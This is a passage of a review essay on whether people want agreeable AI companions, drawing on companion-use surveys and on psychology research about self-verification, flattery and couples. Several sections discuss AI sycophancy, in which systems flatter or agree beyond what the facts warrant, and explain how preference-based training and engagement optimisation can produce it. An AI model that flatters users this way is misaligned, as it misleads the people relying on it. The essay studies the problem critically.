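# Do users seek out agreeable AI companions, and what follows from that

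## AI companions and the kinds of agreement they offer

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or personal support. Some companies sell systems designed for this. Replika, an app launched in 2017, lets users design and name an avatar and choose a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. Character.AI lets users talk with a large cast of characters, many of which other users wrote. Many people also have personal conversations with general assistants such as ChatGPT, which its developer, OpenAI, presents mainly as a tool for getting things done. Both kinds of system have a reputation for agreeing with their users, and psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether people want that agreement and how it affects them.

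*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion by what it provides to the person, whatever its designer intended. A definition based on product labels would miss too much. For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who had used either Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week over at least a month, and interviewed 30 heavy users. People mostly used each product as it was branded, but some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for fans of each product, so the study shows that this crossover happens but provides little evidence of how often.

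### How many people use them

The count depends heavily on the wording of the question. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that only 4% said they use them for companionship. The shares are higher among adults under 30, at 20% for support and 7% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

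A survey three months later produced a much larger number. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as AI companion users. It counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Of the group, 31% said they considered their chatbot a friend. That is about 8% of internet-using adults, which is between Pew's two figures. The surveys therefore differ less in the behaviour they found than in what they count as AI companion use.

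Younger people report more use of AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

Most companion use happens in general assistants. In the Elon sample, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The screening question gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples, which may have excluded a few people who use only companion apps, but that can't explain so wide a gap.

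These survey figures do not measure what share of messages is personal. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This is compatible with the surveys, which count people rather than messages. Someone who sends a hundred messages about spreadsheets and two about her marriage in a month would be counted in a survey as a personal user, even though the two messages, which may matter most to her, are only about 2% of her total.

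### Four replies to one message

Suppose a woman believes that she is bad at her job. One afternoon she sends a client last year's price list, and her manager has to ring the client to put it right. That evening she tells her companion what happened and adds that she is simply no good at this work. The companion might send back any of these:

- Flattering: "You're brilliant at what you do. Anyone could have made that slip, and they're lucky to have you."
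- Confirming: "That fits with what you've told me before. Detail isn't your strong point, and this job is mostly detail."
- Acknowledging: "What a horrible afternoon. No wonder you're still going over it tonight."
- Challenging: "You attached one wrong file. How does that show you're bad at the job, and what would your manager say if you asked her?"

Three of the four replies could pass for agreeable, but they have little in common. The flattering reply is pleasant but contradicts her, because she said she was bad at her job and the companion told her she was brilliant. The confirming reply accepts her claim in full and is the harshest of the four. The acknowledging reply takes no position on her competence. The challenging reply disputes what she said but leaves her with a better opinion of herself than the confirming one does.

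Her belief about her work is a self-view, a firmly held belief about oneself, good or bad. Self-enhancement theory predicts that she will prefer the flattering reply, because people seek favourable feedback whatever they think of themselves. Self-verification theory predicts that she will find the confirming reply more convincing and perhaps more comfortable, because people seek feedback that confirms their self-views, even negative ones. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, point out that the theories make different predictions only for people with negative self-views, like her. For someone who thinks well of her own work, a compliment is both favourable and confirming. Researchers therefore cannot tell the two motives apart if they recruit only confident people or never ask participants what they think of themselves.

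People may want a low opinion of themselves confirmed because they use their self-views to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to act, so a self-view that suddenly fails to hold is unsettling even when the news is good. Ashokkumar and Swann (2020) argue in *The Saboteur Within* that praise which clashes with a self-view leaves the recipient feeling misunderstood. On this account, people want feedback that matches what they believe about themselves, so praise can be too strong even for confident people. A woman who considers herself a competent bookkeeper, for example, gets no confirmation from being called a genius.

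The woman in the example doesn't need to have low self-esteem in general, either. *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) found that the same people sought favourable feedback about their strengths and unfavourable feedback about their weaknesses, whatever their overall self-esteem. In the same conversation, she might enjoy hearing that she is a good friend but be irritated to hear that she is good at her job.

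Validation is a looser term that covers any reply affirming the user's feelings, views, actions or worth. These are different things, so a claim that companions "validate" people means little without specifying which one. The flattering reply validates the woman's worth, the confirming reply validates her view of herself, and the acknowledging reply validates her distress. In the Elon survey, 55% of companion users agreed that AI validates their feelings. Taken literally, this describes the acknowledging reply, though respondents may well have had warmer replies in mind.

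Sycophancy is agreement or praise that a system gives because the user would like it, when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. The same reply can therefore be sycophantic in one case and not in another. If the woman's last three appraisals were excellent, telling her she is good at her job is accurate, and the confirming reply is sycophantic if she wanted to hear it. If she makes a mistake like this every week, the flattering reply is the sycophantic one. The acknowledging reply is less likely to be sycophantic because it assumes only that she had a bad afternoon and is upset, which she has said herself. But it can still imply too much. "No wonder you're upset" acknowledges how her evening is going, while "no wonder you feel like a failure" comes close to agreeing that she is one.

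Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, note that earlier studies measured sycophancy as agreement with false statements, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, or failure to question how the user framed a problem. Their own experiments compare up to three versions of one model. The sycophantic AI affirms the user's views and reasoning, the neutral AI offers several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging AI questions the user's views and gives counterarguments. All three received the same instructions on tone and style. Because language models tend to affirm users by default, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating phrases from the neutral AI's first draft.

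This three-way design has become common, but it fits some conversations better than others. In the longest of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering or had already taken an unwise step, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreeing with the user in those conversations usually also means making the user look good, but the two differ for the woman with the price list. An AI instructed to support her views could reasonably give either the confirming reply or the flattering one, and an experiment that labels both "sycophantic" cannot show which she wanted.

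Feeling understood is different from praise and confirmation. It is the user's sense that the other party grasps and cares about their situation, which relationship researchers call perceived partner responsiveness. The acknowledging reply is meant to produce this feeling. But if Ashokkumar and Swann are right, the confirming reply could also produce it, and the flattering reply could destroy it.

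### What people say they want and what they choose

With AI companions, people's stated preferences (what they say they want) can differ from their revealed preferences (what they choose, rate highly or come back to). The work of Ibrahim and colleagues contains an example of each. In one study, 228 people described a personal problem and then rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. They valued emotional support, meaning understanding and care, much more from the person (by 0.77 standard deviations), as they did esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (by 0.64). There was no detectable gap for practical information. In another study, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions of the AI, unlabelled and in random order, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to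 continue with. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best.

The two studies used different participants, and the earlier one compared sources of support without asking whether an AI *should* agree with its user. Together, they don't establish that people deny wanting an agreeable AI and then choose one. Still, people who expect mainly information from a machine may be drawn to something else once they start talking to it.

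Neither kind of preference is automatically the truer one. Knox and colleagues describe a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Handing over the cigarette satisfies the immediate desire but defeats the desire about what to desire. Similarly, the woman might pick the flattering reply at night and sincerely say the next morning that she would rather have had help checking her attachments. Behaviour is also ambiguous. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users, all of them recent users, said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. They may secretly like it, or they may put up with it because the same chatbot also fixes their CVs.

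Developers can build such preferences into a model through preference-based training. A model writes two or more replies to the same message, and people mark the one they think is better. Developers use a large collection of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would favour and to score new replies. They then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its replies score higher. If people pick the flattering reply slightly more often than it deserves, the reward model can learn that bias, and further training can make the assistant more flattering without anyone writing a rule in favour of flattery. The result also depends on who makes the comparisons. A paid rater who reads the woman's message has no stake in her opinion of herself and would probably think the confirming reply cruel, whatever she might have thought of it.

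Whether agreeable companions are a cause for concern depends first on whether people prefer agreement, and if so, whether they want praise, confirmation or the feeling of being understood. It also depends on whether agreement does them good over weeks as well as over one evening, whether markets reward it, and whether training amplifies any lean towards it in human judgments. Products that win and keep more users tend to displace the others or be copied by them, a process known as market selection. But users also stay for price, memory or habit, so a taste for agreement need not decide which product survives. Market selection and training can merge when a company trains directly on how long people keep talking. Knox and colleagues name XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as a system that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. A weak preference for agreement could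 have a large effect after market selection and training, or the effect could fade if users tire of being agreed with or developers correct for it. A preference for praise would also lead to a different product from a preference for having one's worst opinion of oneself confirmed.

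## Self-verification theory and the evidence for it

William Swann, a social psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, set out self-verification theory in the early 1980s. It holds that people want their opinion of themselves confirmed, even when that opinion is low. Swann had been studying how people come to behave as others expect them to. Swann (1987) recalled that most people in those experiments did so, but some fiercely resisted the labels others put on them, apparently because they had views of their own.

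According to self-verification theory, children draw conclusions about what they are like from how other people treat them, and grow more certain of these conclusions as the evidence builds up. Kwang and Swann note that by the middle of childhood, they begin to prefer evaluations that fit these conclusions. This process does not favour flattering self-views. A girl whom everyone treats as clumsy forms a belief about herself that is as useful for prediction as another girl's belief that she is graceful.

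People defend their beliefs about themselves partly because it would be unsettling to find them wrong. In their 1989 work on strengths and weaknesses, Swann and colleagues also gave a practical reason that applies even to someone with no interest in self-knowledge. People act on their opinions of each other. For example, a manager who overrates a bookkeeper gives her work she can't do, and one who underrates her talks down to her.

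### How people defend a self-view

People can choose company that already agrees with them, and they can also persuade others to agree. *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) describes experiments that Swann and Read ran in 1981. People who suspected that someone found them more likable than they found themselves tried to correct the impression, even though this meant making it less favourable. People with negative self-views also spent longest studying remarks about themselves when they expected the remarks to be unfavourable, and they later remembered more of the unfavourable ones. People with positive self-views did the reverse. Someone who notices and remembers the feedback that fits her view of herself will conclude that nearly everyone shares that view, whether or not they do.

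If unwelcome feedback still reaches people, they can dismiss the person who gave it as a poor judge, or withdraw. Married people are less intimate with spouses who see them much more or less favourably than they see themselves. Resisting feedback seems to protect people's self-views, at least for a while. In a small experiment by Swann and Hill (1982), people who had a chance to correct a mistaken evaluator changed their self-views less than those who did not.

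### Choosing a critic

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) asked people which of two evaluators they would rather meet, one with a favourable impression of them or one with an unfavourable impression. People tended to choose the evaluator whose impression matched their own view of themselves, even when that view was negative.

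The participants talked into a tape recorder as they made their choice. Ashokkumar and Swann quote one participant with a negative self-view who liked the favourable evaluation but doubted it was correct, and felt the critic "seems to know more about me". Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler concluded from the recordings that people with negative self-views chose critics mainly because the critics' opinions made sense to them. People with positive self-views had two reasons to choose an admirer, who was both pleasant and believable.

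Several findings count against other explanations for why people with negative self-views choose the critic. Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi (1992) found that mildly depressed students still preferred to meet the critic when they could do an unrelated task instead, which suggests that they weren't only avoiding disappointing the admirer. People also ask for unfavourable feedback when they have no evaluator to meet, so thinking that the admirer is a bad judge of character and therefore poor company can't be the whole explanation. If people wanted criticism in order to settle doubts about themselves, they should seek it most where they are unsure, but Swann and colleagues point out that people seek confirmation most for the self-views they hold with certainty.

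Time to think also affects which evaluator people choose. People need only notice that praise is favourable to like it, but to find it unconvincing they have to recall their self-view and compare the praise with it. Hixon and Swann (1993) give this as the reasoning behind experiments that Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert published in 1990. The researchers rushed some participants and had others rehearse a phone number while they chose an evaluator. Under these conditions, people with negative self-views leaned towards the favourable evaluator. Swann reports that they switched to the critic once they could think freely. He suggests that people may then weigh the costs and benefits of each option, and may change their minds again.

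The same person can therefore want praise at first and criticism a minute later, so an experiment that requires quick judgements will tend to show a preference for praise.

### Depressed participants

Critics objected that most of this research used students whose self-views were only mildly negative, and that people with clinical depression might be too miserable to want more bad news. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, tested this with 73 people in three groups: people with current major depression, confirmed by a structured interview; people with low self-esteem who were not depressed; and people with high self-esteem. After participants filled in questionnaires, the researchers told them that two graduate students had each written a personality assessment from their answers, but that there was time to read only one. To help them choose, participants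 saw two short summaries, one describing a confident and well-adjusted person and the other an unhappy and insecure one. Everyone saw the same two summaries.

Of the depressed participants, 82% chose the unfavourable summary, as did 64% of the low self-esteem group and 25% of the high self-esteem group. The gap between the first two groups was not quite statistically significant. Whether a summary seemed true mattered most. Depressed participants rated the unfavourable summary 7.9 and the favourable one 5.7 on an 11-point scale of accuracy, while the low self-esteem group rated the two almost equally. In that group, all 11 who found the unfavourable summary more accurate chose it, and 8 of the 11 who found the favourable one more accurate chose that.

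Depressed participants still showed some interest in good news. When Giesler and colleagues asked people to rank five of their own attributes by how much they wanted feedback on each, all three groups tended to put their better attributes first. But only 36% of depressed participants ranked their best attribute first, compared with 58% of those with high self-esteem. Self-verification alone does not explain this difference, because praise for an attribute that depressed participants already rated highly would have confirmed what they believed.

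People with negative self-views did not enjoy the criticism they asked for. Giesler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which unfavourable feedback upset such people, yet they asked for more of it when they could choose what to hear next.

### Telling the two motives apart

Both motives can operate in the same person, so researchers need a way to measure each. Suppose F is +1 for favourable feedback and −1 for unfavourable feedback, and S is a person's self-view, scored so that the average person in the study gets zero. How much she wants a piece of feedback can then be written as:

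wanting = a + b·F + c·S + d·F·S

The main effect of praise, b, is how much people prefer favourable feedback on average. Self-enhancement theory predicts that b will be positive. The interaction, d, is how much the preference for praise grows as self-views improve, and self-verification theory predicts that d will be positive. The other two numbers, a and c, affect only the general level of interest in feedback. A person's wish for praise minus her wish for criticism is 2(b + d·S), where S is her self-view. If d is positive, she prefers criticism only when S is below −b/d.

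A study can therefore find a solid interaction, and so support self-verification theory, even if nobody in it prefers criticism. In the depression study, however, the depressed group did prefer it. When participants rated how much they wanted to read each assessment on an 11-point scale, the depressed group favoured the critical one by 1.9 points, while the high self-esteem group favoured the flattering one by 1.0.

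In *Do people want to be flattered or understood?*, Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues (2013) found a different pattern among 86 American and Taiwanese students chosen for very high or very low confidence in their social skills. Each student read two sets of ratings, supposedly from people who had seen their questionnaire, and rated how well each evaluator understood them. In both countries, the difference between the two evaluators' scores clearly depended on the students' self-views. But the favourable evaluator scored 7.0 on average and the critical one 3.2, and even American students with negative self-views strongly embraced the favourable ratings. This is some evidence against the claim that people feel misunderstood when praise clashes with their self-view. In a separate online experiment with Americans and Indians that used short verbal descriptions, people with negative self-views did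 rate the criticism as more accurate. Seih and colleagues suspect that people find it less threatening to agree with vague words than with low numbers.

### What the studies show together

Kwang and Swann gathered studies that had measured participants' self-views and could therefore test both motives. They expressed each effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the relationship is perfect. An r of .30 means that a factor accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's responses. These are their averages after they removed studies that did not provide a fair test:

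| Outcome | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking (such as judging whether feedback is accurate) | 38 | .18 | .30 |
| Feeling (such as mood after feedback) | 25 | .29 | .13 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | .05 | .19 |

Praise generally feels better than criticism, but people more readily believe feedback that fits their self-views. The finding about belief is the less surprising of the two, and it is weak evidence of what feedback people want, because a woman who considers herself shy will call the word "shy" accurate whether or not she wants to hear it.

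Studies of feedback seeking bear more directly on what people want, and in them the stronger motive depended on how researchers measured it. Self-verification was stronger when participants had to choose one piece of feedback over another (.32 against .18), but self-enhancement was stronger when they rated how much they would like each piece (.41 against .27).

Kwang and Swann report that self-verification has a small but statistically significant lead over self-enhancement in feedback seeking overall. However, their test uses the number of participants, 1,624, as its sample size, although each study supplies only one measurement of the gap between the two effects. That gap varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of .25, so an average difference of .03 across 19 studies could easily be chance. The lead for thinking is doubtful for the same reason. The differences for feeling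 and for relationship quality are large enough to remain significant when the number of studies is used as the sample size.

The results also differ by who ran the studies. Swann was an author of ten of the 19 studies on feedback seeking. Weighted by sample size, those ten average .23 for self-verification and only .05 for self-enhancement, while the nine by other teams average .26 and .37. It is reassuring that other teams found self-verification to be about as strong, but they also found much stronger self-enhancement. Part of the difference arises because more of the other teams used preference ratings, which tend to favour praise. The results table also lists a self-enhancement effect of exactly zero for five of Swann's ten studies, perhaps because the reviewers entered non-significant results as zero.

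### Why the risk of rejection matters

Self-verification theory predicts that people will seek confirmation of a low opinion of themselves only when it does not threaten the relationship, because a relationship can supply confirmation only while it lasts. A woman with a low opinion of herself may want the company of a man who agrees with it, but not if he is likely to leave her because of it.

In a laboratory study by Rudich and Vallacher (1999), participants believed that the critical evaluator was likely to reject them. The usual pattern reversed, and people with negative self-views were especially keen on the favourable evaluator (self-verification effect = −.62). Kwang and Swann excluded this study from their averages because it mixed criticism with rejection, but it is some of the most direct evidence that the risk of rejection limits self-verification.

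For couples, they had to infer the risk. They classed dating relationships as high-risk because the partners were still deciding whether to stay together. They also classed studies of married couples as high-risk if the researchers had asked about overall worth or about qualities central to the relationship, such as warmth. The low-risk group contained studies of how spouses saw more specific traits, such as intelligence. A husband who agrees that his wife is bad at sums is less likely to seem to want a divorce than one who agrees that she is cold.

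The averages fit the prediction, but the evidence from couples is limited. Only five studies involve a low risk of rejection, and the studies were sorted without directly measuring how likely rejection seemed to the people involved. The categories also differ in how specific the self-views are, which might explain the results instead. The theory predicts a weak self-verification effect in dating couples, but Katz and Beach (2000) found an effect of .88 in one study of them, the largest in the review.

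### The dispute over which motive is stronger

Many psychologists regard self-enhancement as a more powerful motive than self-verification. Sedikides and Gregg (2008) called it both universal and prepotent, meaning it overrides competing motives. The evidence is broad. People take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, predict better futures for themselves than for the average person, and believe they are less biased than others. Reviewers have often cited experiments by Sedikides (1993) as the decisive comparison of the two motives.

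Kwang and Swann reply that five of Sedikides's six experiments did not measure participants' existing self-views and so could not test self-verification, as he acknowledged. The remaining experiment found effects of almost the same size, .50 for self-enhancement and .46 for self-verification. Kwang and Swann make the same argument about dozens of other studies, because about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views, which praise would confirm.

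This is a sound objection to treating those studies as proof of self-enhancement, but it doesn't make them evidence for self-verification. The objection also means the dispute has little bearing on what most people want to hear about most of their qualities, as long as the praise is not excessive.

The evidence for self-enhancement is clearly stronger than the evidence for self-verification when studies measure feelings, and defenders of self-enhancement can still argue that feelings are the best guide to what people really want. Kwang and Swann see no reason to trust feelings over choices. They suggest, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that praise may feel good because it usually comes with other good things, such as a job offer or a new friend. They conclude that neither motive dominates, which fits the evidence better than the claim that one does.

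### Reactions that people do not report

The data on feelings come almost entirely from questionnaires, and people may say that praise made them happy because they think it should have. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues, in *Consistency over flattery* (2013), looked for reactions that are harder to control. They had about 150 students at Berkeley and Harvard give a speech in a mock job interview. The two interviewers, at random, either smiled, nodded and praised the student's clarity, or frowned, shook their heads and said the speech could be clearer. The researchers recorded the students' blood pressure during the question-and-answer session that followed.

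On the questionnaires, students felt worse after criticism whatever their self-esteem. But among students who were criticized, blood pressure rose more in those with higher self-esteem. In students with low self-esteem, praise seemed to raise blood pressure more than criticism did, but this difference was only marginally significant. At Berkeley, observers who watched the videotapes without sound judged that criticism visibly upset students with high self-esteem, whereas the expressions of those with low self-esteem did not differ reliably between praise and criticism. At Harvard, the students made collages after the interview, and professional artists rated those by students with low self-esteem as more creative if the interview had been critical.

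Ashokkumar and Swann later wrote that praise left people with negative self-views feeling "threatened". The results support the weaker claim that criticism puts less strain on people who expect it. Ayduk and colleagues acknowledge that blood pressure responds to how people think about a situation as well as how they feel. The interaction was also not significant at either university alone. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a cheerful answer on a questionnaire fully captures a person's reaction.

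### Making praise believable, and criticism kind

Several of the more recent studies that Ashokkumar and Swann review examine how people with low self-esteem could benefit from praise that clashes with their self-view, if such praise is hard to accept. Kille, Eibach and colleagues (2017) found that people with negative self-views discounted compliments from their romantic partners because the compliments did not match how they saw themselves. But when they thought about a compliment as a concrete remark about one thing they had done, they were as pleased by it as people with high self-esteem. On this account, the woman who sent out the wrong price list might dismiss "you're brilliant at your job" but accept "you handled that phone call well".

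Zunick, Fazio and Vasey (2015) asked people to write about why they had succeeded at something in the past, which implied that the success was their own doing. Those with negative self-views then rated their ability higher and kept going after a later failure. Vázquez, Gómez and Swann (2018) extended the theory to groups and found that people thought less of outsiders who praised their group too highly. These studies broaden the theory but do not repeat the original partner-choice experiment. Much of the early work also used fewer than 100 participants.

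Accurate criticism can also help people if it comes from someone who is clearly on their side. Finn and Tonsager (1992) built warm, supportive relationships with people who were waiting for therapy, then gave each person feedback that matched their self-views. Some of it was harsh, such as telling people they were depressed, angry or obsessional. Swann reports that two weeks later, the people who received feedback had higher self-esteem and were functioning better than a comparison group who received none.

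Swann offers two explanations. Hearing an expert agree with them may have shown these people that they were at least good at knowing themselves. It may also have made them feel less alone, because someone had taken the trouble to find out who they were. He sums up their reaction as "you seem to know all my shortcomings but still like me". However, the comparison group received no feedback, so the experiment cannot show that confirmation was what helped. More flattering feedback that was also warm and personal might have helped as much.

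Swann notes that people tend to feel a partner's failings reflect on them, so a spouse who shares someone's low opinion of herself may come to reject her for it. A therapist doesn't have this stake, and can agree that a patient has a particular fault while making clear that the patient is still welcome.

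## Partners who confirm and partners who challenge

Participants who chose a critic in Swann's laboratory expected to spend a few minutes with a stranger, but many people talk to an AI companion for months. The closest well-studied parallel is a relationship between a couple. Psychologists have asked whether people are happier with a partner who sees them as they see themselves or with one who thinks better of them than they do. They have also studied what happens when people want themselves or their partner to change.

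### Dating and married couples

In 1994, Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon published a study of 176 couples, some dating and some married. Both partners rated themselves and each other on qualities such as attractiveness, athletic ability and musical talent, and reported how intimate they were. Dating people were most intimate with partners who rated them favourably, while married people were most intimate with spouses who rated them as they rated themselves, even when that rating was low. In 1992 the same three researchers had found a similar pattern for commitment in another group of married people.

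Swann and his colleagues thought that people who are dating mainly want to know they are winning each other over, whereas spouses have more to lose from being misjudged because they share the work of a household.

The 1994 study cannot show that people's wishes change when they marry, because it compared different couples at a single point in time. Some couples whose views of each other clashed may have broken up before marrying, leaving fewer of them in the married group. Closeness may also lead to agreement. If a woman confides in her husband that she feels stupid, for example, he may come to see her that way too.

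Experiments avoid some of these problems, but their results on this point are mixed. Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships*, describe a 2006 experiment by members of their team. People in longer, more committed relationships responded best to appraisals from their partner that matched how they saw themselves, while people in newer relationships preferred flattering ones. In the team's 2010 experiment, relationship length made no detectable difference, but most of those couples were dating and in their early twenties, so there were few long relationships to compare.

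### Positive illusions

Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, came to a different conclusion about marriage. They recruited 98 dating couples at the University of Waterloo in Canada and 82 couples they called married, although 22 of these were engaged or living together. Most of the second group were visitors to a science museum in Toronto. Each person rated themselves, their partner, their ideal partner and a typical partner on 21 qualities, such as patient, moody and witty, using a nine-point scale. They then answered three questions about how happy they were with the relationship.

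People generally rated their partners more favourably than the partners rated themselves. The averages were 6.5 against 6.2 in the married group and 6.7 against 6.3 in the dating group. Among dating couples, only the women rated their partners more favourably than the partners rated themselves. The men's ratings of their girlfriends matched the women's self-ratings, which were already high.

Murray and colleagues used "illusion" to mean whatever a person saw in a partner that the partner's self-rating did not account for. They estimated that people who idealised their partner one standard deviation more than others did were 0.34 standard deviations more satisfied in the married group and 0.53 in the dating group. For being idealised, the figures were 0.20 and 0.24. Being idealised is more relevant to whether people want to hear agreeable things about themselves, and its effect is about half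 as large.

The researchers also tested self-verification directly, by checking whether the benefit of a partner's good opinion depended on the person's self-view (the interaction, d, in the formula given earlier). Among married people, the benefit did not depend on self-view, and even those with low self-esteem tended to be happier when their partner thought well of them. Among dating women there was an interaction, but it was in the opposite direction to self-verification and disappeared when the researchers left out one extremely dissatisfied woman. The least satisfied husbands were those whose wives had a relatively low opinion of themselves and who shared that opinion of their wives, which fits Swann's own warning that such a husband may come to reject his wife.

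This is good evidence that admiration is associated with happiness, but weaker evidence that confirmation is unrelated to it. The analyses of married people used 75 couples, so a correlation had to reach about .23 to be statistically significant. Kwang and Swann's average effect of self-verification in relationships with a low risk of rejection was .19, and a sample of 75 would miss a real effect of that size more than half the time.

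The two teams also asked about different qualities. Swann's were mostly public and easy to check, whereas many of Murray's, such as warmth and tolerance, are more open to interpretation. A man who keeps failing his driving test will get little from his wife's praise of his driving, but he may be glad to hear that he is kind. Murray and colleagues considered this explanation and still found no self-verification when they looked only at the more concrete traits on their list. They also gave part of their sample one of Swann's questionnaires, and idealisation was again associated with satisfaction. But everyone who completed it was dating, and Swann expects dating people to prefer flattery, so this check did not test his claim about marriage.

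Murray and colleagues acknowledge that idealising a partner may result from satisfaction as well as contribute to it. A later study, *Tempting Fate or Inviting Happiness?*, followed newlyweds through their first three years of marriage. Satisfaction fell markedly overall, but people who had idealised their partner most at the start showed no decline. That makes it harder to dismiss idealisation as a passing effect of a happy period. But this result covers only the satisfaction of the person who idealised, not that of their spouse.

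### Admiration combined with accuracy

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we define "seeing someone accurately" precisely. Suppose the woman who sent out the wrong price list rates herself 3 out of 10 for organisation, 5 for numeracy and 7 for patience. If her husband rates her 5, 7 and 9, he is two points too generous on every quality but agrees exactly about where she is stronger and weaker. If he rates her 9, 7 and 5, he is just as generous on average but reverses her strengths and weaknesses. Lackenbauer and colleagues call the size of the overestimate "positive bias" and the agreement about the pattern "tracking accuracy". The two can vary independently, so a partner can supply both.

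Neff and Karney looked for this combination in two studies that followed newlyweds, published in 2005. Nearly all the newlyweds adored their spouses in general, but they differed in how accurately they saw specific qualities. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *But does Natasha like my books?* (2006), wives who were more accurate gave more support, felt more in control in the marriage and were less likely to divorce. Accuracy made no such difference for husbands. Lackenbauer and colleagues point out that because almost everyone adored their spouse, Neff and Karney could not test whether adoration itself helps. The studies also measured how accurately people saw their spouses, not how people reacted to being seen accurately. In a separate sample of 288 newlywed couples, *Accuracy and Biases in Newlyweds' Perceptions of Each Other* found that accuracy and positive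 bias each predicted the perceiver's satisfaction.

To test how a partner's perceptions affect the person perceived, Lackenbauer and colleagues brought 55 couples into a laboratory in Ontario. In separate rooms, the partners rated themselves and each other on ten traits related to warmth and intimacy. A computer then showed each person a graph of their own ratings next to fake ratings attributed to their partner. The researchers randomly varied whether the fake ratings followed the ups and downs of the person's self-ratings closely (an average correlation of .90) or loosely (.37), and whether they were about as high overall or about 1.7 points higher on a ten-point scale.

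People felt better understood when the line followed their own closely (6.1 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale). Raising the line made no difference to how understood they felt, but it made them expect the relationship to last longer (6.3 against 5.5). On a broader scale of how positive and intimate the relationship felt, accuracy and positive bias each added about a third of a point. The benefits added up, so people whose graph had both were the most positive.

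Because participants were randomly assigned, this is the clearest evidence that the two kinds of feedback have different effects. However, it only shows how people reacted to three minutes with a graph. The lines were also always at least as favourable, on average, as the person's own, so the experiment compared degrees of kindness and included no real criticism.

In most of this research, a partner counts as "accurate" if they agree with what the other person thinks of themselves, and nobody checks whether either of them is right. If a capable woman believes she is incompetent, a husband who sees her ability counts as having a positive illusion about her. Murray and colleagues discuss the possibility that partners sometimes know people better than they know themselves, but argue against it as a general explanation because people's impressions of their partners also reflected their own ideals.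 The research therefore cannot show how much of the admiration in happy relationships is undeserved, and only undeserved admiration would count as sycophancy.

### Partners who help people change

Partners can also help people who want to change. Drigotas, Rusbult, Wieselquist and Whitton described this process in 1999 and called it the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's idea that his task was to release a figure already present in the stone. The figure stands for a person's ideal self, the skills, traits and achievements they would most like to have. A partner affirms the ideal self by drawing those qualities out. According to the model, the person then moves closer to the ideal and the relationship improves.

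*Sculpted by Love* divides affirmation into how a partner sees someone and how the partner behaves towards them. Suppose the woman with the price list would like to become organised. Her husband might notice how well she planned their last holiday (perceptual affirmation) and ask her to plan the next one (behavioural affirmation). He would fail to affirm her ideal if he laughed at it, or if he warmly encouraged her to become more outgoing because he would like to be outgoing himself.

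*The Part of Me That You Bring Out* (Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2009) measured this in several ways. The first study involved 187 couples in North Carolina who had recently moved in together, become engaged or married, or planned to do so soon. Participants rated, for example, how much their partner's behaviour allowed them to be their best self. They also listed the six most important parts of their ideal self, such as finishing a master's degree or getting out more, and scored their progress on each from −4 (further away) to +4 (closer). They completed a 30-item questionnaire on the health of their relationship. The researchers then filmed each couple discussing one of each partner's goals for six minutes, and trained observers rated how the partners behaved.

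In this study and three others, people whose partners affirmed their ideal selves moved closer to those ideals and had better relationships. Partners who already had the qualities a person hoped to develop were more likely to affirm that person's ideal self. The researchers suggest that such partners may know better ways to reach the goal, or may simply set an example.

Happy people might rate their partner, their progress and their relationship highly without one causing the others. Rusbult and colleagues reduced this problem by also using reports from partners and friends, an eight-day diary, an experiment and measurements over time. Still, most of the evidence on affirmation comes from observational studies of couples, and it may be easier to encourage someone who is already making progress.

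Affirmation seems compatible with self-verification theory, even though the husband sees his wife as more organised than she considers herself. She wants to become organised, and the holiday gives her a reason to believe that she can. This fits Kille and colleagues' finding that people with negative self-views accept compliments about particular actions.

### When criticism solves problems

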